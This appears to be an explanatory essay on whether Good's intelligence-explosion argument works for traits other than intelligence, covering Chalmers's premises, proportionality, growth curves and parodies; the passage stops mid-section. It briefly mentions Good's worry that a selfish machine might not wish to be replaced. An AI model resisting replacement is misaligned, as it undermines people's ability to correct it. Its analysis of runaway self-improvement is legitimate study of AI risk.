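# Whether only intelligence could drive an intelligence explosion, or whether speed, strength or another trait could do the same

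## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The statistician Irving John Good gave the standard argument for it in 1965, in a few sentences near the start of a long paper about brains and computers. Much of the later debate has been about whether machines could ever become intelligent enough to start the process. But Good's argument has a simple form, and it is not obvious that intelligence is the only trait that fits it. A trait here is any property that comes in degrees, such as strength, running speed or skill at design.

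### The passage and its premises

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a definition. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest of the argument follows in four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
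3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until machine intelligence has left human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are close to Good's wording. The fourth is a reconstruction, because Good went straight from the third to saying there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

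Step 1 is true by definition and leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine. The argument rests on step 2. A machine that beat every human at chess, translation and mathematical proof but was hopeless at designing machines would have successors only as good as human engineers could make them. Unlike skill at chess, design ability (how good a system is at designing machines, including itself and its successors) can be used to make machines that have more of it. Good counts design as a part of intelligence, so in his argument intelligence both increases and drives the increase.

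Good's earlier versions of the idea show that the argument does not require superiority at *every* intellectual activity, since they keep the point about design without the sweeping definition. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), Good suggested that a machine would probably go from intellectual inferior to intellectual superior once it could do its own programming. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he required only a machine "good enough" to work on designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, then one with that of the baby Newton. They would teach this last machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

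### What Good left unstated

Good left a comparison unfinished in step 3. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, but a runaway requires machines better than the ultraintelligent machine itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that humans designed the first such machine, so it lies within the range of what humans can design. Because the machine is a better designer than they are, it can go beyond that range and design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to the machine it designs.

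In Good's argument, the chain of ever-better machines continues only if the second machine is a better designer than the first. The first machine excels at design by definition, but Good describes its successor only as "better". If the successor improved in mathematics or running costs but not in design ability, the chain would stop there. Good expected the step to repeat, since he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, but he gave no argument for this forecast.

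Good also did not say how large the gains would be. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a more intelligent one, as in step 4, but even if the series never ends, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) explains the missing condition by comparison with a nuclear chain reaction. He argues that a runaway requires each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were one half, the first improvement would lead to half an improvement, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, and all the later improvements together would only equal the first.

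Good had considered a related worry. In the 1962 essay he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but called it "odds on" that it does not. Even if he was right, that would not settle whether an intelligence explosion would happen. In the shrinking series, the process never produces a machine twice as intelligent as the first, even though nothing in nature forbids one.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

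Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at or above the level of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. The premises are these:

- *Equivalence*: there will be AI before long.
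- *Extension*: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
- *Amplification*: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are longer timescales than such predictions usually give. In 1962, Good himself guessed 1978. Each premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of energy, deliberate prevention or lack of interest. Good had noticed that lack of interest could be a problem. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

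Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. The extension premise rests on the claim that people will reach AI by a method they can keep improving. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but can't be improved in this way, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution seem to meet the requirement.

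Chalmers uses Good's reasoning in the amplification step of his argument. He numbers the machines in order of descent and requires each to be more intelligent than its creator by at least a fixed margin. The argument does not require intelligence to grow without limit. If the margin is 10% and superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the fixed margin, arguing that a series of ever smaller increases converges to a limit. Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* points out that a fixed margin rules out such a series. This is logically correct, but it leaves open why the margin should hold. Chalmers answers with an assumption that Good left out, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. He regards this as the key issue and was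 mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a symposium of 26 papers had concentrated on it.

Chalmers states two other assumptions. The first is that intelligence is a real property and that two systems can be ranked by how much of it they have. Without this, "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning. He drops this assumption later in the paper, in a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with any capacity of the right kind. The second is that intelligence and speed are conceptually independent, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. Under this stipulation, a runaway increase in speed alone would not count as an intelligence explosion, however dramatic its effects.

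### Senses of "singularity"

Writers often call an intelligence explosion a singularity, but they use the word in different senses. In the loose sense that Chalmers identifies, it means a period of ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, borrowed from mathematics and physics, it means a point at which some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Chalmers reserves the word for a sense between these two, Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite.

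Evidence for one sense of "singularity" may be worthless for another, and Yudkowsky complains that people confuse them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates smooth historical curves to predict dates, whereas the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge held that nobody can foresee what minds greater than human would do. Both have used the word "singularity", but the strong forms of their claims contradict each other. They also conflict with the strong form of Good's claim, that progress would depart from the historical curve once machines took over the design work.

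In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the singularity and expected that without it there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". This claim concerns what would make the outcome important, and leaves open whether some other trait could grow explosively by the same mechanism.

The strict sense is the least realistic. Chalmers accepts that known physics rules out unlimited growth in speed or intelligence, and argues only that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits. Good's conclusion would still matter if the increase were finite but very large.

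### Kinds of growth

Words like "explosion" and "runaway" cover several different curves, and simple number series are enough to tell them apart.

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, as in 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. In super-exponential growth, the factor keeps rising without limit, as in 1, 2, 6, 24, 120, where the multipliers are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Such a series eventually overtakes every exponential one, even from far behind. This one at first falls behind a series that starts at 1 and multiplies by ten each time, but it pulls ahead at the twenty-second term.

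All these numbers are finite, however long the series runs. Singular growth is the more extreme case in which a quantity passes every finite level before some fixed date, so its curve on a graph approaches a vertical line. Whether this happens depends on how long each step takes as well as on the series. In the plain doubling series, growth is exponential if every doubling takes a year. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, then infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and growth is singular.

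The generation time is how long one pass around the loop takes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that it has been neglected, and that singular growth, which would reach infinity in a finite time, is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If each generation took at least a day, only finitely many could occur before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. Growth could still be faster than any exponential. Ord thinks that growth that is super-exponential but not singular has received too little attention, and that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-based models suggest.

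However, Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns, where extra input brings more than proportionate extra output, tend to produce radical growth in the models he reviewed. But a model's assumptions stay fixed, while real conditions may change. World population, for example, long followed a hyperbolic trend, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) describes how falling fertility was already breaking that trend long before 2026, the year in which the curve would have become infinite.

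The shape of a growth curve for intelligence also depends on the scale used to measure it. If a test scores successive machines at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the growth is exponential, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the growth is linear. Chalmers concedes that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one on which it fails, so he restricts himself to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. This is less of a problem for running speed and lifting strength, which have standard physical units.

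### Putting another trait in the place of intelligence

During a discussion in Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested to Chalmers that the argument might apply to teaching. A superteacher would be someone trained to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity, including teaching teachers. So a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow.

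Chalmers was unsure whether to call the superteacher argument an analogy or a parody, but he took it seriously enough to look for the flaw. He doubted that anyone knows how to train a superteacher. He also doubted that a teacher who is 10% better than another produces pupils who are 10% better at teaching, especially near the limits of the human brain. Both doubts are about the facts of teaching, not the form of the argument, and the same doubts could turn out to apply to machine design.

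Teaching is at least an intellectual activity, but one could make an argument of the same form for a runaway increase in a physical trait, such as running speed or strength. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued for a "speed explosion", in which faster processors speed up the design of still faster processors. Would Good's argument still work if any of these traits replaced intelligence?

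## The cheetah and elephant objection

The objection is easiest to see with a trait that nobody expects to explode. Imagine that cheetahs could argue, and that one of them rewrote Good's argument with running in the place of thinking. It would begin by defining an ultrafast machine as one that far outruns every cheetah. An elephant could begin with an ultrastrong machine, which far outlifts every elephant. Both parodies then follow Good line by line:

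| Line | Good | The cheetah | The elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. | An ultrafast machine far surpasses every cheetah at every kind of running. | An ultrastrong machine far surpasses every elephant at every kind of lifting. |
| 2 | Designing machines is an intellectual activity. | Designing machines is a kind of running. | Designing machines is a kind of lifting. |
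| 3 | So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. | So an ultrafast machine could design faster machines than cheetahs can. | So an ultrastrong machine could design stronger machines than elephants can. |
| 4 | Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, until machine intelligence has left human intelligence far behind. | Those machines could design faster ones again, and so on, until machines have left cheetahs far behind. | Those machines could design stronger ones again, and so on, until machines have left elephants far behind. |

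The parodies are more tempting without their second line. The cheetah parody then becomes the claim that a machine faster than any cheetah would produce a still faster one, which would produce a faster one again. Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with the argument without also finding fault with Good's.

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a conference talk against fears of runaway AI, contains a parody of this sort about a robot that tells jokes. Engineers redesign the robot every day until its sense of humour is good enough that they take its advice. Over one weekend it rewrites itself repeatedly, and by Monday it is so funny that everyone who talks to it dies laughing. The parody was aimed at the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of an intelligence explosion, also called *Superintelligence*. The same talk uses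 cheetahs in an argument for the opposing side. Motorcycles are faster than cheetahs, so evolution came nowhere near the limit for speed, and it may have come nowhere near the limit for intelligence either.

Someone who tells such a parody may be making any of three complaints. The first is that the reasoning must be bad, because it would also prove that speed and strength will explode, which is absurd. The second is that Good picked intelligence arbitrarily from a long list of traits. The third is that creatures overrate whatever they happen to be good at, and clever people who write about intelligence may be doing the same. These complaints need separate answers, because a logical mistake would ruin the argument even if the people making it weren't vain, while their vanity alone wouldn't make it wrong.

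### Testing the parodies line by line

The first line of each column is a definition. A cheetah could define an ultrafast machine just as Good defined an ultraintelligent one, but neither definition shows that anyone can build the machine.

The parodies fail because their second lines are false, while Good's is true. Designing a machine is an intellectual activity in the ordinary sense, because it consists of solving problems. To design a faster runner, an engineer has to choose the length of the legs and the material of the tendons, then work out whether the result will stay upright at full speed. None of this requires the engineer to run, and designing a stronger crane doesn't require lifting.

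The third line follows from the first two in every column, so the cheetah argument is as valid as Good's. If a machine beat every cheetah at every kind of running, and if design were a kind of running, then the machine would beat every cheetah at design. But a parody discredits a pattern of reasoning only when its premises are as believable as the original's. Otherwise, the absurd conclusion may be due to a false premise rather than the reasoning. Here it is due to the premise that design is a kind of running, which Good never used.

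The third line of the cheetah parody would be of little use even if it were true. Cheetahs design nothing, so a machine that can design anything at all is already a better designer than a cheetah. Good compared his machine with humans, who both set the standard for intelligence and build the first machine. Chalmers relied on humans doing both when he argued that the machine could design something better than itself. In the parody, cheetahs set the standard but engineers build the machine, and being faster than a cheetah doesn't make the machine a better designer than the engineers who built it.

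A cheetah could defend a weaker version of the second line. Engineers have to test their prototypes, and a faster prototype finishes its test run sooner, so running does contribute something to design. But if test runs take up 2% of the time needed to design a new model, even infinitely fast running would shorten the work by only 2%. Similarly, an elephant could point out that someone has to carry the steel. Carrying it faster gets the machine built sooner, but it doesn't improve the design.

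The fourth line has a separate fault. Suppose the ultrafast machine happens to be a good engineer and designs a faster runner. Nothing in the argument makes the new machine better at engineering, so there is no reason to expect it to design a successor. Good's argument has the same gap, because "better" need not mean better at design. He could close it by requiring each machine to be better at design, which is one of the activities his definition covers. The cheetah's definition covers only running, so the same repair would add a second trait.

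The joke-telling robot is a harder case, because judging results is part of design, and a robot that is good at judging jokes can tell which version of itself is funnier. But it can know that a joke works without knowing which line of its code to change. Idle Words avoids this difficulty by making the robot a little smarter as well as a little funnier with each revision, and by having it improve the part of itself that does the improving. The explosion of humour therefore depends on the robot getting better at design.

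### Design ability and the rest of intelligence

This reply to the parodies shows that design ability matters, but not that everything people call intelligence does. Idle Words objects that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, an understanding of human behaviour, proficiency with language or the capacity to make correct predictions. Only one of these is design ability, and the parody works against some of the others almost as well as it works against running. For example, an "ultrafluent machine" might surpass every human translator, but designing machines is not translation, so we couldn't infer anything from its fluency about what it could design.

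Good defined his machine as superior at design, but a real machine may not be. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) argued that believers in a runaway confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. His example was deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, which had greatly improved speech and image recognition. The systems that recognised speech had done nothing to improve deep learning, and people had worked out every advance in the method. AI systems have since begun to help with AI research, but Walsh's distinction does not depend on the example.

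Walsh also pointed out that people find it much easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general. IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century. This is weaker evidence, because people cannot redesign their own brains or build new ones, whereas an AI system might be able to inspect its own program and write another. Idle Words doubts that such access would help much. A surgeon can't find the part of the brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure, because everything in a brain is connected to everything else. Artificial minds may turn out to be just as interconnected. This objection applies best to a system that alters itself, since one that designs a successor from scratch, as engineers do, need not locate its own talent for design.

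Some writers start the argument from the narrower trait. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who say the transition begins when programmers build an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". The cheetah objection doesn't apply to this version, which already specifies skill at design. But this version supports a weaker conclusion than Good's, since a machine could be superb at designing AI systems and still be a poor judge of people. To conclude that machines would surpass human intelligence in every area, one must also assume that their other abilities improve along with design.

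Good's second premise partly answers the charge that his choice of intelligence was arbitrary. It lets us test any trait, whoever has it, by asking whether designing a better machine is a use of that trait. Running and lifting fail this test and design ability passes, so there is a reason to prefer intelligence to running speed, at least insofar as intelligence includes design. But other traits may pass a similar test. Chalmers's superteacher does, since teaching teachers is a form of teaching. And if "ultrafast" meant doing everything faster, including design, the cheetah's second premise would no longer be silly.

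### The suspicion of vanity

The writer Venkatesh Rao (2021) made the complaint about motive in a series of tweets, *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*. He mainly argued that clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters "in the grand scheme of things". He noticed that the people most convinced that general AI is coming also tend to be sure they are the smartest people around, and he thought this was no coincidence. In his view, a certain kind of person does well in the present form of civilisation, assumes that this form is permanent, imagines a god-like version of themselves at the end of it, and then worries that machines will get there first.

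Rao illustrated this with his own talent for two-by-two diagrams, which sort things into four boxes by two questions. He compared the fear of superintelligence to worrying that somebody will discover the ultimate two-by-two and destroy the world with it. Most talents, he added, don't lead people to such fantasies. He listed intelligence, physical strength, cunning and beauty among the few that do, because anyone who has one of them can come to see the whole world in terms of it. On this view, a very strong person would be about as likely as the elephant to believe in ultrastrong machines.

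Walsh made a related objection, which he called the "anthropocentric" argument. He saw no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point after which machines improve rapidly, as many descriptions of the singularity do. Human intelligence is one stretch of a spectrum that runs from cockroaches through mice to people, and it is unclear whether a machine would have to beat the average human or the cleverest who ever lived. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that humans are less special than they would like to believe, and Walsh expected AI to show the same about human intelligence. He allowed that there might be a tipping point somewhere on the spectrum.

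Unlike Rao, who doubts the importance of intelligence itself, Walsh doubts the importance of the human level. One defence of that level is that humans currently design the machines, so a machine that surpassed them at design would be the first that could improve on the best human work. If crows did the designing, the threshold would be the level of a crow. Walsh considered a version of this defence, in which humans are special because they alone can build things that amplify their intellects. He replied that it assumes its conclusion, that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that is intelligent enough to start runaway improvement. His reply is fair, because a machine that passed the human level would become the best available designer, but its improvements could still get smaller each time. Walsh expected machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he expected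 no runaway improvement.

None of this shows that Good was wrong, because the origin of a belief does not settle whether it is true. A vain elephant who claims that trunks can pick up small coins is still right about trunks, and Good's second premise would be just as true if someone with no pride in their intellect had written it. Vanity can also lead people to the opposite view. Someone who likes to think of human intellect as the highest in nature has a motive to deny that machines could go far beyond it, and Walsh's reminder that humans are nothing special counts against that denial too.

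There is also evidence for the importance of intelligence that depends little on humans' high opinion of themselves. The AI researcher François Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower that lets its owners shape their environment almost at will. A reply on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. Humans do have much more power over the world around them than chimpanzees have, but a trait can give its owners that kind of power without helping them produce more of the trait.

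The suspicion does affect how much weight to give other people's agreement. Suppose a clever reader would have a 90% chance of accepting Good's argument if it were sound and a 30% chance if it were not. Someone who was 50% confident in the argument and learned that such a reader accepted it should become 75% confident. If vanity raised the chance of accepting an unsound version to 80%, the same news should raise confidence only to about 53%. Agreement among many clever readers would then be very weak evidence for the argument, though still not evidence against it.

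Idle Words goes further and recommends what the talk calls the outside view. If visitors in strange robes make an irrefutable case that a spaceship is on its way, a sensible person concludes that they belong to a cult and does not try to refute them. That may be good advice for someone without the time or means to check the case, but it is less useful here, because Good's argument is only four lines long and anyone can examine it. The suspicion is more useful for deciding which parts of the argument to check most carefully. For example, Good gave no argument for the size of the gains, and a reader who thinks highly of intelligence is likely to overlook that. Rao's diagnosis also needs checking, because it rests on his impressions of the people he had followed for about 15 years, and he did not compare them with equally clever people who are unconvinced.

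### Elephants and the search for extraterrestrial life

Scientists had already used elephants in an older dispute about whether to expect intelligent life on other planets. The astronomer Frank Drake, who conducted the first radio search for such life in 1960, believed that brains have become steadily more capable as they evolved, and that life elsewhere would also become intelligent given enough time. The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver argued in *Paleontological Tests* (2007) that this apparent trend comes from how people chose what to measure.

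The usual measure is the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain weight by a power of its body weight, roughly two-thirds or three-quarters. The average living mammal scores 1 and humans score about 8. A graph of the past 200 million years shows the quotient rising towards humans. But researchers chose this trait because humans have so much of it, and the ancestors of any record-holder are almost certain to show a rise towards the record. Lineweaver illustrated this with a "nasalization quotient", nose length divided by body length. His graph of it, which he admitted was crude, rises towards elephants. Most of the groups that split off from the elephant's line kept noses of about the same relative length, just as most that split off from the human line kept brains of about the same relative size.

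Drake's better evidence was that dolphins, birds and some other groups evolved larger brains after their ancestors had separated from ours, which looks like independent movement in the same direction. Lineweaver answered that these groups had inherited the same genetic machinery for building heads and brains as we had, so their evolution was not independent in the way that life on another planet would be. He added that tapirs, aardvarks and proboscis monkeys had evolved longer noses too. Large brains may also not be enough to produce radio telescopes, since dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building one.

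Other writers have imagined elephants judging other species by the standard of the trunk. In *The Language Instinct*, the psychologist Steven Pinker described elephant biologists obsessed with the trunk's uniqueness. Some of them play down the difference between elephants and hyraxes, their small relatives. They have failed to train hyraxes to pick things up with their nostrils, but proudly report training them to push toothpicks around with their tongues. In *Is Human-like Cognition a Fluke or a Trend of Evolution?*, the cognitive scientist Harry Foundalis quotes a later passage in which Pinker rewrote Drake's case with trunks in place of civilisations. He also quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose elephant astronomers wonder whether life on some other world has "crossed the nasal rubicon".

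Foundalis objects that the comparison is lopsided. Humans use intelligence to argue about the importance of intelligence, but an elephant would have to think, rather than use its trunk, to argue about the importance of trunks. Foundalis considers this a minor flaw in the comparison, and he is right to give it little weight. It shows that argument requires thought, whereas Good's claim was about what design requires and how far design can go.

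It remains unclear how rare intelligence is in nature. The biologist Ernst Mayr estimated the chance of a species evolving human-like intelligence at about one in 50 billion, because only one species has developed radio technology. Foundalis replies that a mountain above 8,800 metres could be given a similarly tiny probability, since only one of the billions of bumps on the Earth's surface is that high. Intelligence, like height, comes in degrees. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) also questions how unusual human intelligence is, citing tool use in crows and the ability of wolves and dogs to follow another animal's gaze.

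Lineweaver's point about measurement holds whether or not intelligence is rare. It rules out arguing for an intelligence explosion by extrapolating from the growth of our ancestors' brains. His conclusion about rarity also bears on whether anyone can build the first machine. Chalmers argued that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. If evolution did so only by a fluke, its success is weaker evidence that the task is easy.

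But Good's argument is about what happens once a machine that excels at design exists, and that doesn't depend on how often natural selection produces such abilities. Selection lengthened the trunk and enlarged the brain in the same way, by favouring some inherited variations over others, and no ancestor of ours designed a better brain for its children. But a person who understands how machines learn can now use that understanding to build a machine that learns better, while an elephant with an unusually skilful trunk can stack logs faster but can't use her trunk to give her calf a better one.

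## What makes a trait amplify itself

A trait is self-amplifying if having more of it makes a system better at producing systems with even more of it. Skill at design may be such a trait. A correlated trait increases because a self-amplifying trait does, but does not contribute to the growth. For example, if machines that are better at design also happen to be better at chess, each generation will play better chess than the last, but its skill at chess will not help it build the next one.

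### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers drew this distinction for the version of his argument that does without a single measure of intelligence. That version has three assumptions:

1. Some capacity G is self-amplifying. An increase in G goes along with a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more of G than they have themselves.
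3. People care about some other capacity H, which correlates with G, so that a large enough increase in G always produces some small increase in H.

Chalmers concludes that, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will explode with it. In Good's argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could instead be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

He also gives a formal version. Let G(x) be the score of system x for the capacity, and let G′(x) be the highest score of any system that x is able to create. The capacity is self-amplifying relative to x if two conditions hold:

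- G′(x) > G(x), so x can create a system that outscores it.
- Among the systems downstream from x, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. If a scores higher than b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

A system is downstream from x if a chain of creators leads from x to it and the score rises at every link. Suppose human programmers score 100 and the best program they can write scores 110. The program's score is 1.1 times theirs, so by the second condition the best program it can write scores at least 1.1 × 110 = 121. That program can write one that scores at least 133, and after n generations the score is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

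If the first condition fails, so that a system can't produce anything with more of the trait than it has itself, the trait can shrink with each round. A sharper original gives a proportionately sharper photocopy, but if every copy keeps only 90% of the sharpness of the one before, ten rounds of copying leave 35% of the original's sharpness. Chalmers calls the corresponding problem for intelligence a failure of takeoff, in which people turn out to be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves.

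Chalmers doesn't require the correlated capacity, H, to grow as fast as G, as long as every level of H can be reached at some level of G. If a hundredfold increase in H took a thousandfold increase in G, and G grew by 10% a generation, H would take 73 generations to increase a hundredfold, rather than the 49 it would take if it grew as fast as G. The designers also don't need to have more of H themselves, if they get better at creating systems that do. Chalmers gives the example of happiness. A superb designer may not be happy, but it may know how to create happy systems.

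The proportionality thesis is the second condition applied to intelligence. Chalmers points out that it only has to hold within some class of systems, and for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

His definition is still stricter than the one at the start of this section, which counts any feedback, however weak. A trait can meet that weaker definition and soon stop growing.

### Ten generations

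The table follows five imaginary traits, all of which start at 100.

| Generation | Running speed (km/h) | Design ability, gaining 10% each time | Design ability, with gains that halve | Strength, with an improving designer | Strength, with an unchanging designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 115.5 | 121 | 120 |
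| 5 | 125 | 161 | 120.6 | 161 | 150 |
| 10 | 150 | 259 | 121.3 | 259 | 200 |

Suppose human engineers raise a robot's running speed by 5 km/h with each new model. They would add the same 5 km/h if the robot had started at 200 km/h. The robot's speed does not affect the size of the next gain, so speed here is not self-amplifying.

If design ability starts at 100 and grows 10% each generation, it reaches 259 after ten generations, a gain of 159 points. If it started at 200, it would gain 319 points, because a better designer takes bigger steps. If the percentage gain instead halves each generation, as in Chalmers's shrinking series, ability that starts at 100 levels off at about 121. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that positive feedback doesn't imply runaway growth, because the existence of a loop doesn't determine how fast anything grows.

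Strength is a correlated trait. It starts at 100, and in each generation it gains 10 units multiplied by the designer's ability, which starts at 1. If that ability grows by 10% a generation, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and strength reaches about 259 after ten generations. If the ability stays at 1, every gain is 10 and strength reaches 200.

With an improving designer, the figures for strength are the same as those for design ability. Someone who had only the strength measurements could easily conclude that strength was driving its own growth, so a rising curve is weak evidence about which trait is responsible. Finding the cause requires changing one trait while holding the other fixed. Doubling the designer's ability doubles the later gains, while doubling the first machine's strength leaves them unchanged.

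### Wealth, persuasion, tools and neutrons

Chalmers's argument is about cognitive capacities, but it would work for any trait that met his conditions. Wealth at compound interest meets them. At 5% a year, £1,000 becomes £1,629 after ten years and £2,000 becomes £3,258, so twice the wealth produces twice the gain.

But wealth depends on other people's work. A savings account grows because borrowers use the money and pay interest on it, which they can't do indefinitely. If a fortune of £1 million grew at 5% a year in a £3 trillion economy that grew at 2%, it would equal the whole economy after about 515 years, so the rate of return would have to fall long before then.

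Persuasion is less straightforward because the number of persuaders is easily confused with their skill. Suppose an evangelist converts two people, each of whom converts two more, and so on. The tenth round adds 1,024 evangelists, and the thirty-third would need more people than are alive. The number of evangelists amplifies itself until no one is left to convert, but none of them needs to be more persuasive than the first.

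For skill at persuasion to amplify itself, a good persuader would have to produce better ones. They could train them, which faces the same doubts as Chalmers's superteacher, or attract a bigger crowd and pick out the most gifted recruit. If persuasive talent follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2 and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so each tenfold increase in the crowd adds less than the one before. Selection also can't find anyone more persuasive than the most persuasive person alive. Skill at persuasion therefore probably amplifies itself only weakly.

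Manual dexterity seems more promising, since a steady hand makes finer tools, which allow finer work. But this makes the tools more precise without making the hand any steadier, and a watchmaker's apprentice inherits only the tools.

Even precision doesn't grow by itself. A lathe that copies its own screw passes on the screw's errors and adds more. Toolmakers get round this with clever methods, such as grinding three metal plates against one another in turn until all three are flat, which requires no flat plate to begin with. Precision therefore amplifies itself only with the help of design ability. Chalmers allows for such cases, noting that two capacities can be jointly self-amplifying if high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. Gains in precision must stop, at the latest, when the tools are working at the scale of atoms.

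In a nuclear chain reaction, the trait that amplifies itself is the number of free neutrons. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more. If an average of two of these split other nuclei, one neutron leads to 1,024 after ten rounds, but if the average is 0.9, it leads to only 0.35 on average. The reaction involves no skill, and a neutron in the tenth round is no better at splitting nuclei than the first. The reaction ends when the fuel runs out or the heat blows the fuel apart.

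*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies a similar threshold to AI research. Its reproduction number depends on how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity, what fraction of that benefit survives testing and deployment, and how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose a small improvement could raise research productivity by 3%, half of that survives, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1, or 1.5. Because this is above 1, the effects grow from one development cycle to the next. If further progress became 2% harder, the number would be 0.75 and the effects would fade. The paper also shows that a system can rise above 1 for a while and then drop back as the remaining problems get harder, much as a chain reaction slows when it uses up its fuel.

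Wealth and free neutrons thus meet the condition while investments and fuel last, and the precision of tools meets it when someone supplies the methods. Traits other than intelligence can therefore amplify themselves, even in things that can't think. If design ability has an advantage over these other traits, it is that a designer may be able to remove whatever limits its progress. For example, a machine that has exhausted one way of improving its successors can search for another. Chalmers made this point in 2012 in reply to McDermott, who had objected that no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers agreed that a single method was unlikely to lead all the way to superintelligence, but expected more intelligent systems to keep finding new ones.

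### Objections to proportionality

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis only briefly. He thought a 10% gain in capacities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next gain of more than 10%. He also compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their ability to design things was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance.

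The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, criticizes the comparison on two grounds. Turing worked when computing was new and the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so his success doesn't show that returns stay high later on. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

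Chalmers could reply that his general argument needs only design ability. But Thorstad points out that the machines Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, and that Turing's achievements suggest he had a large lead over other people. These criticisms are convincing, but they only remove a piece of evidence for proportionality.

Thorstad also gives five reasons to expect growth to slow down. First, he thinks the hypothesis he opposes needs extraordinary evidence because it makes an extraordinary claim, that growth will be exponential or faster until machines reach superintelligence.

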